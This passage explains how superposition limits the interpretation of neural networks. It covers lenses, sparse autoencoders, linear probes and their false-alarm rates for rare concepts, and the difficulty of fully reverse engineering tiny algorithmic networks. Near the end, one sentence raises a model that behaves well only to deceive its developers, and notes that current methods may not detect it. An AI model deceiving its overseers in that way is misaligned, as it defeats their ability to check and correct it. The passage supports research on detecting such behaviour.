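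Simpler tools also remain useful. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which uses averaged derivatives to read concepts from a model's intermediate layers. The lens applies a single linear map at each layer, yet it can reveal intermediate steps in the model's reasoning. Another edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool.

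### Which kinds of interpretation superposition obstructs

Whether capable models are "incompatible by default" with interpretation depends on what the interpreter wants to do. Superposition most directly undermines reading neurons one at a time, because a list that gives each neuron one meaning can't then be complete. Work by Arora and colleagues suggests that such a list can still help explain particular behaviours. Training a model to be sparse makes the list more useful, but takes considerably more compute.

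Detecting a named concept is much easier. With labelled examples, researchers can train a classifier, or probe, to detect French text without knowing any other feature. Garg and colleagues point out that the probe doesn't have to line up with the concept's own direction. If the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, a probe perpendicular to "happy" can still read "cat" exactly.

Interference limits how precise a probe can be, especially for rare concepts. Suppose 300 features with random directions are active in a layer of 4,000 dimensions, all with value 1. The interference in a simple dot product is typically about 0.27. With a threshold halfway between 0 and 1, the probe gives a false alarm on about 3% of tokens. For a concept present on one token in 10,000, that is more than 300 false alarms for every real case. A trained probe can do better by avoiding the features that interfere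 most, and many concepts last for a whole passage, which gives the probe several chances to detect them. Detection can work very well for a broad, common property such as French, which was detected almost perfectly in even the narrowest of Sarkar and Deka's student models.

A probe can only find concepts that someone thought to look for. Unsupervised tools can suggest concepts nobody had named, but researchers then have to check each one separately. Finding a concept in a model also doesn't show how the model will use it. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are enough for the most serious failures, such as a model that behaves well only to deceive its developers.

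Full reverse engineering faces the problems of unknown directions, missing variance and curved features all at once, and superposition contributes to at least the first. But removing superposition might not be enough. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into the next, which has 432, but failed to understand it fully. A network that small may still share neurons between features, but it can't hold millions of features, so much of the difficulty must lie in working out how even a few hundred parameters combine to produce an answer.
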